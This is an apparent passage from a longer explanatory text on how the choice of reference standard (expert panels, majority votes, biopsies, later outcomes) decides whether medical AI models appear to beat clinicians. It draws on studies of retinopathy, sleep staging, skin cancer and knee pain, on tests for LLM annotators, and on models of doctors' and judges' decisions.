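A model can learn from blood tests that show whether patients have an infection, but no test shows which stage of sleep someone was in. A technician decides by looking at brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity in 30-second segments and applying a manual that leaves some cases open. Eye doctors likewise judge diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, by assigning one of five grades to photographs of the back of the eye.

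Experts often disagree about such cases. *Dreem Open Datasets* (Guillot, Sauvet and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which more than 2,500 sleep scorers agreed on 82.6% of segments overall, but on only 63% of those in N1, the lightest stage of sleep. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that two eye doctors gave the same photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time. When a doctor graded a photograph again later, the two grades matched only 70.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement between doctors therefore seems to come from each doctor's own inconsistency, which a model can average out.

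### From several readings to one label

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to merge several clinicians' independent readings of a case into one label. Researchers can take a majority vote, ask a senior clinician to settle disagreements, or have the clinicians discuss each disputed case until they agree. Researchers train the model on these labels, or on labels that take less work if there are too many cases. They then score the model and individual clinicians against a consensus on new cases.

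Discussion can correct errors that a majority vote would leave in place. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately and then discuss the ones they disagreed on. After discussion, the specialists found moderate or worse disease in 210 photographs. A majority vote of their separate grades had missed 25 of these. Dust on the camera lens often caused disagreement because it looks like a small lesion, and the same dust can appear in many photographs. A doctor who recognises the dust can point it out to the others.

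### Diabetic retinopathy

In 2016, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs that ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. According to Guan and colleagues, the network found 97.5% of the cases that needed referral to a specialist and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the others. The reference standard was a majority vote of doctors.

Krause and colleagues built a successor using about 1.6 million photographs, mostly with routine grades from a screening programme. They used another 3,737 photographs, which specialists had graded by discussion, only to choose the network's settings. The table compares the model with doctors on the 1,813 test photographs, using the specialists' consensus as the truth. The last column measures agreement with the consensus on all five grades, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

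| Who grades the photographs | Moderate or worse cases found | False alarms | Agreement on five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 75–76% | 0.9–2.5% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% | 1.9% | 0.87 |
| Retina specialists, individually | 74–82% | 0.7–0.9% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Majority of three specialists | 88% | 0.6% | 0.91 |
| Model | 97% | 7.7% | 0.84 |

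The model missed only 6 of the 210 cases but wrongly flagged 123 of the other 1,603 photographs. The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed 34 and wrongly flagged 31. The difference is partly because the researchers set the model to flag doubtful cases, which suits a screening test. Across all settings, they judged the model about as good as an individual doctor. On the five grades, it did no better than the best ophthalmologist and worse than the majority vote of three ophthalmologists. The specialists' scores are probably too high, because their own opinions shaped the consensus.

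Krause and colleagues credit the small set of discussed cases with much of the improvement over the 2016 model. The chance that the model would rate a diseased photograph above a healthy one rose from 94.2% to 98.6%. But they also used sharper images, a newer network and more than ten times as many training photographs. Sharper images alone raised the figure to 96.0%. Krause and colleagues did not test a version with all the other changes but without the discussed cases, so it is unknown how much those cases contributed.

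### Heart rhythms and brain waves

*Cardiologist-level arrhythmia detection and classification in ambulatory electrocardiograms* (Hannun, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) compared a neural network with cardiologists on one heart recording from each of 328 patients. A committee of cardiologists labeled the recordings by consensus. Individual cardiologists agreed with one another 72.8% of the time.

The network learned to recognise 12 kinds of heart rhythm from 91,232 recordings. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* reports that its F1 score was 0.837, compared with 0.780 for the average cardiologist. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The review cautions that these scores came without confidence intervals. The 328 test recordings average about 27 per rhythm, and the rarer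 rhythms presumably had fewer.

*Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics* describes a 2020 study by Zhu and colleagues in which the margin was similar. Their network, developed on 180,112 heart recordings, correctly diagnosed 80% of 828 new ones. Physicians with more than 12 years of experience averaged 75%.

*Development of Expert-Level Classification of Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) introduced SPaRCNet, a network that identifies five kinds of seizure and seizure-like activity in brain waves. The neurologist Brandon Westover says in BIDMC's *Computer Program Identified Seizures with Expert-Accuracy, Researchers Demonstrate* (2023) that the program identifies these patterns "at least as well as neurologists with subspecialty training". A companion study, *Interrater reliability of expert electroencephalographers*,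 measured how well experts match a consensus, to establish the level a program would have to reach.

### Sleep staging

Sleep researchers have the best data for separating the panel's contribution from the model's. Guillot and colleagues published recordings of 25 healthy people and 55 patients with sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Five technologists from three sleep centres scored every recording. The researchers used the majority label for each segment and broke ties with the label from the technologist who agreed most with the others.

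SimpleSleepNet is a small neural network trained on the technologists' consensus labels. On unseen recordings of healthy sleepers, its F1 score was 89.9%, compared with 86.8% for the average technologist and 88.7% for the best. On unseen recordings of apnoea patients, it scored 88.3%, compared with 84.8% for the average technologist and 88.0% for the best.

The model's lead over the best technologist is small, and the comparison slightly favours the model. Guillot and colleagues scored each technologist against the other four, so that nobody got credit for agreeing with themselves. They scored the model against the four most reliable technologists, whose labels it had also trained on, whereas the panel for each of those four included the least reliable technologist.

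*SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem. Its system, SOMNUS, averages the predictions of networks with three different designs. The team trained the networks on up to 27,494 recordings from American sleep archives and none from Guillot and colleagues' collection. The table gives the average F1 score over the five stages. The rare stage N1 counts as much as the common ones in this average, which lowers everyone's score.

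| Who scores the sleep stages | Healthy sleepers | Apnoea patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average technologist | 78.6% | 72.7% |
| Best technologist | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| SimpleSleepNet, trained on the consensus | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| SOMNUS, trained on other recordings | 85.2% | 80.2% |

SOMNUS matched the technologists' consensus more closely than any of the technologists did, and more closely than a model trained on that consensus. Recordings in large sleep archives are usually scored by only one person, so panel scoring probably contributed little to SOMNUS's training. The networks seem to have averaged out the scorers' noise over thousands of nights. Combining several networks also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the training data.

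*Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (2026) provides clearer evidence that single readings can be enough. Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues trained a network on 1,642 recordings from MESA, an American archive, to detect arousals, brief wake-like episodes that scorers find hard to agree on. In a random sample they held back for testing, each recording had just one scorer. They then tested the network on 50 recordings from Iceland, each of which ten specialists had scored.

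The median F1 score was 0.61 between the network and a specialist, and 0.57 between one specialist and another. The network scored 0.74 against the specialists' majority and the median specialist scored 0.73, even though the specialists' own votes counted towards that majority.

A model can agree with specialists more than they agree with each other because its answers leave out their individual noise. Suppose half the variance in each specialist's answers is independent noise and the other half is common to all of them. Two specialists' answers then have a correlation of .50, while a model that has learned only the common part has a correlation of .71 with each specialist. The common part includes any mistakes they share, so high agreement doesn't prove that the model is right.

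The network may also have learned from the MESA scorers to mark longer arousals. The arousals it marked had a median length of 9.0 seconds, close to the 9.1 seconds in MESA, while those marked by the Icelandic recordings' scorers had a median of 6.9 seconds. Pitkänen and colleagues suggest that the network may instead be detecting subtle changes that people overlook.

Models don't always beat the scorers. *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* compares a model with four scorers on 27 recordings. Measured against the consensus, the scorers had F1 scores of 0.902 to 0.917, and the model scored 0.905, higher than only one of them. These scorers matched the consensus on N1 much better than Guillot and colleagues' technologists did, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.79 instead of about 0.50, so there was probably less noise for the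 model to remove.

### Predicting each doctor separately

Merging the readings before training discards information about who gave which grade. If one doctor is strict and another careless, the average label for a photograph depends partly on which of them graded it. Guan and colleagues developed a method that keeps this information.

"Who Said What: Modeling Individual Labelers Improves Classification" describes a network trained on 126,522 retinal photographs graded by 54 doctors, most of whom had graded only a small fraction of the collection. The network had 31 outputs. Thirty of these each predicted the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and the last predicted the grades of all the remaining doctors together. Each photograph trained only the outputs for the doctors who had graded it. For a new photograph, the network averages all 31 predictions.

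The researchers then held these predictions constant and learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor, which they could do without any correct answers. For each training photograph, they combined the predicted opinions of the doctors who had not graded it, and adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the opinions of those who had. Simulated doctors get more weight if they help to predict the other doctors' grades, especially if their errors differ from everyone else's.

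They tested the method on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded together through discussion. They left the specialists' own grades out of the training data.

| Training method | Wrong grade out of five | Wrong about referral |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' opinions | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| Labels adjusted for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| Each doctor separately, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
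| Each doctor separately, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
| Each doctor separately, weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% | 9.12% |

The full method made about 14% fewer grading errors than training on the doctors' average opinion. Most of the gain came from predicting each doctor's opinion separately, and the rest came from weighting those predictions. Letting the weights vary by photograph added nothing, perhaps because the doctors were too similar in skill. The experiment supports this way of training but doesn't show that the model beats doctors, because Guan and colleagues did not report individual doctors' error rates on the test photographs.

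Their explanation is that the network learns more from a photograph if it has to predict several distinct opinions instead of one average. Using more detailed labels also helped. A network trained on all five grades was wrong about referral 9.92% of the time, compared with 11.27% for one trained only on whether to refer.

The method gives more weight to doctors who agree with the others, so it can reduce the influence of an unusual doctor but can't correct a mistake that all the doctors make.

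In *Personalized Scorer Modeling*, Hoseini, Baseri and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to Guillot and colleagues' recordings. They trained a separate model on each technologist's labels and recorded which stages it confused. They used these confusions to estimate how much to trust each of that technologist's labels, then added up the evidence from all five technologists to choose a new label for every segment. Classifiers trained on the new labels were 86.1% accurate on healthy sleepers, compared with 85.0% for the dataset's original consensus.

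However, each set of labels was tested against itself, so the higher figure shows only that the new labels are easier to predict. If every segment were labeled "awake", the labels would be perfectly predictable but useless. The F1 score for N1 fell from 34% to 32%.

### More cases or more readings?

A hospital that can pay for 3,000 readings could have doctors read 3,000 cases once each or 1,000 cases three times each. Guan and colleagues offer a way to compare the two. They estimate the value of a noisy label by how much information it carries about the truth. If there are K equally common answers, and a reader is right with probability q and spreads the errors evenly, the information is

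log K + q log q + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(K − 1))

With K classes, a correct label carries log K of information, so dividing the information in a noisy label by log K gives its value as a fraction of a correct label. Guan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by giving 80% of the training images a random wrong label. The formula predicts that 60,000 labels this noisy are worth about 1,150 correct ones, and training on about 1,000 correct labels gave similar results.

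Suppose the hospital's doctors choose between two equally common diagnoses and are independently right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives these values:

| How the hospital uses 3,000 readings | Equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|
| 3,000 cases, one reading each | 834 |
| 1,000 cases, three readings each, keeping every vote | 594 |
| 1,000 cases, three readings each, keeping only the majority | 518 |

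Labeling a new case is more useful than getting another reading of the same one, because a second or third reading partly repeats the first. Recording only the majority label also hides whether the vote was unanimous or split.

The regression formula from the removals example supports the same conclusion. If m estimators visit each home and the firm pays for N visits in total, the extra error from limited data is about k(m·Var(z) + Var(e))/N. This error is smallest when m is 1. Repeated visits reduce the noise in each label, but the firm sees fewer kinds of home.

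These calculations assume that another case costs no more than another reading, and that errors are random. The first assumption can fail for a rare disease, because the hospital may already have every case it can find and can only buy more readings. The second fails when most doctors make the same mistake, such as taking dust for a lesion, and single readings won't correct it. The single readings should come from many doctors, because if one doctor reads every case, that doctor's habits will bias the labels.

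None of these studies compares the two strategies using the same number of scorings. SOMNUS beat the model trained on consensus labels, but it used roughly 150 to 300 times as many scorings. Guillot and colleagues' network needed only seven training recordings to match the average technologist on healthy sleepers, and 15 to match them on apnoea patients. A night contains about a thousand segments, so seven recordings provide thousands of examples. A few carefully labelled nights can therefore be enough to build a useful model for one clinic.

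The evidence favours having many training cases read once each and saving repeated readings and discussion for a small set of test cases. Researchers may miss a real improvement if the reference standard is noisy. Krause and colleagues found it easier to tell whether a change had helped their model when they scored the model against grades reached through discussion instead of by majority vote.

### New hospitals and rare conditions

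Models trained at one site can perform much worse at another. When Guillot and colleagues trained their network on healthy sleepers in France and tested it on apnoea patients at Stanford, its F1 score was 62.6%, compared with 88.3% when they trained it on the Stanford patients. The drop was smaller in the other direction, from 89.9% to 84.8%. The sites differed in both equipment and patients, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

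A model trained on a large dataset from one source can still fail on data from other sources. Dei Rossi and colleagues trained a network on a single archive of more than 8,000 recordings, and it failed on other collections. When they added six newer archives to the training data for SOMNUS, its performance improved on five of seven outside collections but fell slightly on the archives it had already trained on.

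SOMNUS also did worse in ordinary hospital practice than the comparison with technologists suggests. On 8,410 recordings from a hospital in Bern, whose patients had the full range of sleep disorders, its average F1 score across the five sleep stages was 71.6%. Accuracy was lower for men, for the very young and old, and for people with severe apnoea. Combining several networks did not remove these differences.

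For a typical 50-year-old woman, the networks overestimated N1 by nearly half an hour and underestimated deep sleep by 10 to 30 minutes. Some of this may reflect different scoring habits in Bern.

*Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales* (2025) reports that programs for finding epileptic spikes in brain recordings often mistake interference for a spike. The paper's own model, SpikeNet2, was therefore trained on "hard negatives", examples without spikes that a program could easily get wrong.

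Rare conditions are difficult to learn and to test. Only about 6% of the segments in Guillot and colleagues' recordings are N1, and Hoseini and colleagues found that all five technologists agreed on 12% of those. SOMNUS's F1 score for N1 was 61% on healthy sleepers, far below its scores for the other stages. Krause and colleagues' test set contained 16 photographs of proliferative retinopathy, the most severe grade. Their model graded 12 of them correctly and the other four one grade too low, which would still have led to a referral. With so few photographs, its true rate of recognising that grade could be from about 50% to over 90%.

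## How the choice of reference standard decides who wins

When the reference standard is a panel of clinicians, a model "outperforms clinicians" if it agrees with the panel more often than individual clinicians do. If the model has learned the panel's mistakes, its wrong answers are counted as correct, and a clinician who gets those cases right is counted as wrong.

Suppose a hospital has photographs and biopsy results for 100 skin lesions, each either cancerous or harmless. A panel of dermatologists classifies the photographs and gets 10 wrong, and a model copies the panel exactly. A clinician correctly classifies 6 of those 10 lesions and 86 of the other 90.

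| Reference standard | Model's score | Clinician's score |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 100% | 90% |
| Biopsy | 90% | 92% |

The clinician disagrees with the panel ten times and is right six times. But a researcher who had only the panel's verdicts would count all ten disagreements as the clinician's errors and conclude that the model was perfect.

With two possible answers, a reader and the panel disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. For 100 cases, this gives

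score against the panel = 100 − reader's errors − panel's errors + 2 × errors they share

The model shares all ten of the panel's errors, so it scores 100 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 100. The clinician makes eight errors and shares four of them with the panel, so the clinician scores 100 − 8 − 10 + 8 = 90. Even a fairly inaccurate panel would rank the two correctly if they shared the same number of errors with it.

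### Skin lesions with two sets of labels

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of reference standard can matter. The researchers used 804 images of biopsied lesions, half melanomas and half ordinary moles. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals classified the images, with an average of 21 judging each one. The researchers trained one network on the dermatologists' majority verdicts and another on the biopsy results, then scored both networks against both standards on 384 of the images.

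| Who classifies the images | Score against the majority | Score against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of dermatologists | 100% by definition | 65.1% |
| Model trained on the majority's verdicts | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Model trained on biopsy results | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The model trained on the dermatologists' verdicts beats the model trained on biopsies by more than 10 points when both are scored against the dermatologists' verdicts, but loses by almost 10 when both are scored against biopsy results. By the formula above, the model trained on verdicts repeated about 65% of the majority's mistakes, compared with 37% for the model trained on biopsies.

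Measured against biopsy, the model trained on the dermatologists' majority vote did no better than the vote itself. Combining 21 opinions had presumably already removed most of the noise, as it did with Goldberg's psychologists. The model may still have beaten a typical dermatologist, but the comparison doesn't include individual dermatologists.

Doctors biopsy lesions that worry them, so these images were probably harder to classify than those in ordinary practice. Hekler and colleagues expect accuracy to rise when easier cases are included. They also tested only one network design on a small set of images, so the size of the reversal may differ in other tests.

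### Choosing a fairer panel

One remedy is to have different clinicians label the training and test cases, so that the model gets no credit for copying the habits of particular people. Suppose a new panel also misjudges 10 of the 100 lesions, only five of which the first panel got wrong. The model's score falls from 100% to 90%. If the clinician shares four errors with the new panel, the clinician also scores 90%. This comparison is fairer, but it still doesn't show the clinician's real lead of two points. A second panel also costs more and can't correct mistakes that all dermatologists learn to make.

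If the clinician being scored sits on the panel, researchers can leave out that clinician's vote, as Guillot and colleagues did with sleep technologists. But a panel of three then becomes a panel of two, which has no majority when its members disagree. Researchers also have to score the model against the same reduced panels.

Discussion can catch errors that a vote would miss, as it did with Krause and colleagues' retinal photographs. But every disputed case takes several specialists' time, and a confident or senior member may persuade the others of something false. Researchers also can't leave one reader out afterwards, because that reader's arguments have already influenced the others' answers.

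### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea of leaving one reader out into a statistical test. It is meant to tell researchers whether a language model can replace human annotators, the people who label data. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each case, check whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators.
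2. Calculate the share of cases in which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and the share in which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons.

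Suppose the model agrees with the other doctors better than one doctor does on 15 of 100 images, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The model then does at least as well as the doctor on 80% of the images, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model's figure only has to be significantly above 65%, so the model wins although the doctor did slightly better. A model can therefore pass the test by being good enough to justify the saving, without being better than people.

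Calderon and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. When the models described photographs of skin lesions, they passed on colour features but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

The test assumes that the annotators are competent and that their collective opinion is close to the truth. A model can pass too easily if the annotators are poor, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. They also prove that a model that always gives the annotators' majority answer gets a perfect score, so the model that copied the panel's ten mistakes would get one too. Leaving out one annotator at a time makes the comparison fairer to the model, but it doesn't correct for errors that the model shares with the whole panel.

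When correct answers are available, Calderon and colleagues recommend replacing the other annotators' labels with them and setting the allowance to zero. The test then counts how many people the model beats. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their average of 60 but only one of the three.

The original test requires the same annotators to label every case. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their version repeatedly draws a few human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether the labels now agree less. By default, it tolerates a 10% increase in disagreement. They tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of the combinations, or 47% when each used its best prompting method. This version tests whether a model preserves what the annotators have in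 common, including any shared mistakes.

### What biopsies and later illness cost

A biopsy result doesn't depend on what a panel saw in a photograph, but biopsies are invasive, so doctors perform them mainly on suspicious lesions. This is another case of selective labels. A test made up only of biopsied lesions leaves out the cancers that nobody suspected. If researchers add other lesions and assume they are harmless, some of those labels will be wrong.

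*Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers* describes the same problem with endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the inside of the body with a camera. Suspicious tissue goes to a laboratory, but the examining doctor labels tissue that looks healthy. The laboratory can also be wrong, because a pathologist has to interpret the sample. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* points out that cancer labels often reflect subjective judgments, which can differ between experts and when the same expert repeats them.

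Waiting to see who becomes ill avoids some of this, but treatment can change the outcome. Suppose a doctor correctly identifies 20 patients who would fall ill without treatment, treats them all and keeps 15 of them well. Those 15 will then look like false alarms in the records.

Later illness may also depend on things that no image shows. *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI* (Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict which knees would lose cartilage over the next 12 months. Given one knee that did and one that didn't, the network would rank them correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its lead over trained radiologists was modest, as they scored 58.7% on a similar but not identical task.

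### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Radiologists use X-rays to grade osteoarthritis of the knee on a five-point scale that doctors developed decades ago from white British patients. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a network mainly to predict the pain that patients reported, rather than the radiologists' grade. As a secondary task, the network learned to predict the radiologists' findings, so it partly depended on their judgment. The researchers trained and tuned it on 25,049 observations of knees and tested it on 11,320 from other patients.

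The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%. The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of pain that the grades don't capture and that are more common among Black patients.

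When Pierson and colleagues converted the network's scores into five grades, those grades matched the radiologists' only 49% of the time. Anyone who treated the radiologists' grades as the truth would have concluded that the network was wrong about half the knees. Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on the radiologists' grades, and it predicted them about as well as earlier models built for that purpose. But a model that copies the grades cannot correct for what the grading scale leaves out, even if it removes noise from the grades.

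The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. The researchers simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for joint replacement if it has severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. Measuring severity by the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade raised the eligible share of Black patients' knees from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not test whether these patients would benefit from the operation.

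A network can predict pain from an X-ray without detecting the cause of the pain. Using X-rays from the same collection, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance by using unintended patterns in the data. Pierson and colleagues' network still predicted pain after they adjusted for age, weight, clinic and other factors, and versions of it beat the grades at clinics left out of their training. These results make irrelevant clues a less likely explanation, but Pierson and colleagues could not identify which features of the knee their network was using.

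### When the panel is the right standard

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because their grade is meant to measure joint damage, not pain. For some conditions, expert agreement is part of the definition. Sleep scoring, for example, has no independent test like a biopsy that could show that all the scorers were wrong about a segment. Scorers can still misapply their manual, but experts have to look again to find out.

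A panel's grade can also be the right target because doctors have tested treatments on patients graded that way. If a trial shows that a drug helps patients whom specialists grade as severe, a model that decides who should get the drug ought to reproduce the specialists' grade. Another measure might predict pain better, but the trial wouldn't show whether the drug helps the patients that measure selects.

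Outcomes can be very noisy, as the low figures for knee pain suggest. If the noise is unrelated to the errors of either the model or the clinicians, it doesn't favour either side, and a larger test can make up for it. A larger test can't correct for treatment that prevents the predicted illness, or for a model that shares its panel's mistakes. When a panel's verdict and an outcome are both available, scoring the model and the clinicians against both is worthwhile. Hekler and colleagues did this with their models.

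### Guidance for medical AI

Recent guidance leaves the choice of reference standard to researchers. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out the minimum that such studies should report, after consulting more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has items on who labelled the data, how experienced they were and why the researchers chose their reference standard. It also covers whether the people who applied the standard could see the model's answers, and whether patients had any treatment between the model's test and the reference standard. No item directly covers whether the same clinicians labelled the training and test cases, although full reporting on the other items should make this clear.

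The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The principles, listed in PharmaLex's *Key steps to harmonize Medical Device Software Machine Learning Best Practices*, include keeping training data independent of test data and using reference standards that are fit for purpose. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, describe them as practically identical to principles that the United States, Britain and Canada issued in 2021. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) builds on them with considerations for the whole life of a device.

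The test data has to be labelled by people who did not label the training data. If the doctors who labelled the training data also decide which of the model's answers are correct, the scoring is circular, even when the model is tested on new patients at a new hospital.

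## Predicting experts' decisions to find the causes of their errors

A model of an expert's decisions can also help to explain the expert's mistakes. Researchers can compare it with a model trained on outcomes to see which facts the expert gives too much weight and which the expert overlooks. The comparison also tests how much of human error comes from inconsistency, or noise, rather than from misjudging the same fact in the same way every time.

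### Comparing two models

Suppose the removals firm trains one model to predict its estimator's guesses and another to predict how long moves actually take. The table shows how much each recorded fact adds to the two predictions when the other facts stay the same.

| Recorded fact | Added to the estimator's guess | Added to the actual time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more room | 1 hour | 1 hour | The estimator uses it correctly |
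| One floor higher | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours | The estimator overreacts |
| Customer has changed the moving date | 1 hour | None | The estimator reacts to something irrelevant |
| Customer has lived there for 20 years | None | 2 hours | The estimator neglects it |

A model of the estimator would repeat all three mistakes. The estimator's noise doesn't appear in the table, because both models average it out.

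Private information can't explain these gaps. Suppose people who have lived somewhere for 20 years own more furniture. An estimator who saw the furniture and allowed for it correctly would add two hours for these customers on average, even without knowing how long they had lived there. So if the average guess differs from the average time for homes with the same recorded facts, the estimator either is wrong or has another aim, such as never running late.

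Yes-or-no decisions are harder to interpret. Suppose a judge jails everyone who has more than a 30% chance of missing court. Every local defendant has a 20% chance. Among defendants from out of town, half have no chance and half have a 40% chance, and the judge can tell which is which. The average risk is 20% in both groups, but the judge jails half of the out-of-town defendants and none of the local ones. A defendant's address would predict the judge's decisions but not outcomes, even though the judge made no mistake. A gap between the two models may therefore not be an error, and researchers need further evidence to confirm that it is.

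### Testing for heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) studied how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. The tests are expensive, and some are invasive. The researchers trained a model on tested patients to predict who would need treatment for a blocked artery, then compared its predictions with the doctors' choices.

The recorded test results gave a direct measure of overtesting. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these tests rarely led to useful treatment.

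Undertesting was harder to establish, because nobody knows what a test would have found in a patient who never had one. The researchers looked at what happened to untested patients whom the model rated high-risk. Many soon had serious heart problems or died. But their doctors may have had good reasons not to test them, such as knowing that a patient was too frail for surgery.

To address this, the researchers compared outcomes between hospital shifts when doctors tested more patients and shifts when they tested fewer. Patients don't choose which shift they arrive on, so they are similar across shifts. High-risk patients did better if they arrived during a shift with more testing, but low-risk patients did not. If the only high-risk patients doctors left untested were those who couldn't benefit, extra testing would not have helped.

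Doctors were therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. Financial incentives or fear of lawsuits could explain too much testing, but they don't easily explain both mistakes. A hospital that paid doctors to order fewer tests might eliminate some of the most valuable ones.

The comparison also suggested why the doctors went wrong. Their decisions fitted a simpler model of risk than the one that best predicted outcomes, as if they were considering only a few of the relevant facts. They also gave too much weight to symptoms that stand out or seem typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Chest pain is a real warning sign, but the doctors overreacted to it, as the estimator did to high floors.

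### What a defendant's face predicts

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) looked for the influence of defendants' appearance, which the New York bail records left out. It used 51,751 arrests from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the sheriff's office posts defendants' mug shots online.

The researchers trained one model to predict judges' decisions from each defendant's age, gender, charge and criminal record, and another to predict them from the mug shot alone. Given one defendant whom a judge jailed and one whom a judge released, the two models combined ranked the jailed one as more likely to be jailed 78% of the time. The mug shot model alone did so 62.5% of the time. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time, so the mug shot model achieved 12.5 of the combined models' 28 percentage points above chance, or about 45%. Measured by the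 share of variation explained, the figure is about 27%.

These are shares of the predictable part of the decisions. All the facts together explained only about 11% of the variation in whom judges jailed.

A photograph also shows gender, which affects judges' decisions and accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the mug shot model's predictions. The researchers therefore adjusted for gender, age, race, skin tone and four traits that psychologists already knew influenced people's reactions to faces, such as how trustworthy someone looks. They also adjusted for ordinary people's guesses about whom judges had jailed. These adjustments weakened the relationship between the model's score and the judges' decisions by only about a tenth.

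When people were shown two defendants of the same gender and race and of similar age, they picked the jailed one 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The model was evidently using something in the faces that most people don't recognise, but what it was couldn't be identified from the model's millions of parameters.

### Naming what the model found

A common way to explain an image model is to highlight the parts of a picture that most affect its prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this with a model that estimates age, and the method highlighted almost the whole face. Even more precise highlighting would show only which parts affect the prediction, not what kind of change to them would matter.

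Instead, they trained a neural network to generate realistic mug shots of people who don't exist. They then altered one of these faces in small steps that raised the predicted chance of jail, keeping only changes that still gave a realistic face. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail was 13% for one version of the face and 41% for the other. The two versions differ mainly in whatever affects the prediction, whereas two real defendants would also differ in many irrelevant ways.

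The researchers tested the method on age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older-looking face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

They then showed 54 people pairs of faces altered to change the predicted chance of jail. The participants guessed which face had the higher chance and were told the right answer after each guess. They were right about half the time at first and about 67% of the time after 30 pairs. When asked what distinguished the faces, nearly 40% of the participants described how well-groomed the person was.

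To find another feature, the researchers trained a new model on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone. A new group of people looked at faces altered with this model, and about 22% of their comments described how full or heavy the face was.

The researchers had outsiders name the features because an expert might see almost anything in the altered faces, as in an inkblot. Other participants, who had not seen the altered faces, then rated real mug shots for each feature. Judges were more likely to release defendants whom these participants rated as well-groomed or heavy-faced.

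| Defendants compared | Difference in the share jailed |
|---|---|
| Highest and lowest quarters by the model's face score | 20.4 points |
| Men and women | 10.2 points |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 points |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 points |
| Charged with violent and non-violent crimes | 4.8 points |

These differences are not adjusted for other facts, so they don't show how much judges care about each feature. Most of what the model detected has not been named. The two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27% of the variation in its predictions.

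People who work in the courts apparently didn't know about these features. The researchers asked 15 staff of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what leads judges to jail someone. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Their guesses about whom judges had jailed were about as accurate as the model's, but seemed to be based on different things.

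### Is the reaction to faces a mistake?

A judge might reasonably react to a defendant's face if it were a sign of risk. Released defendants with higher face scores were more likely to be arrested again, so Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether this link fully explained the judges' behaviour.

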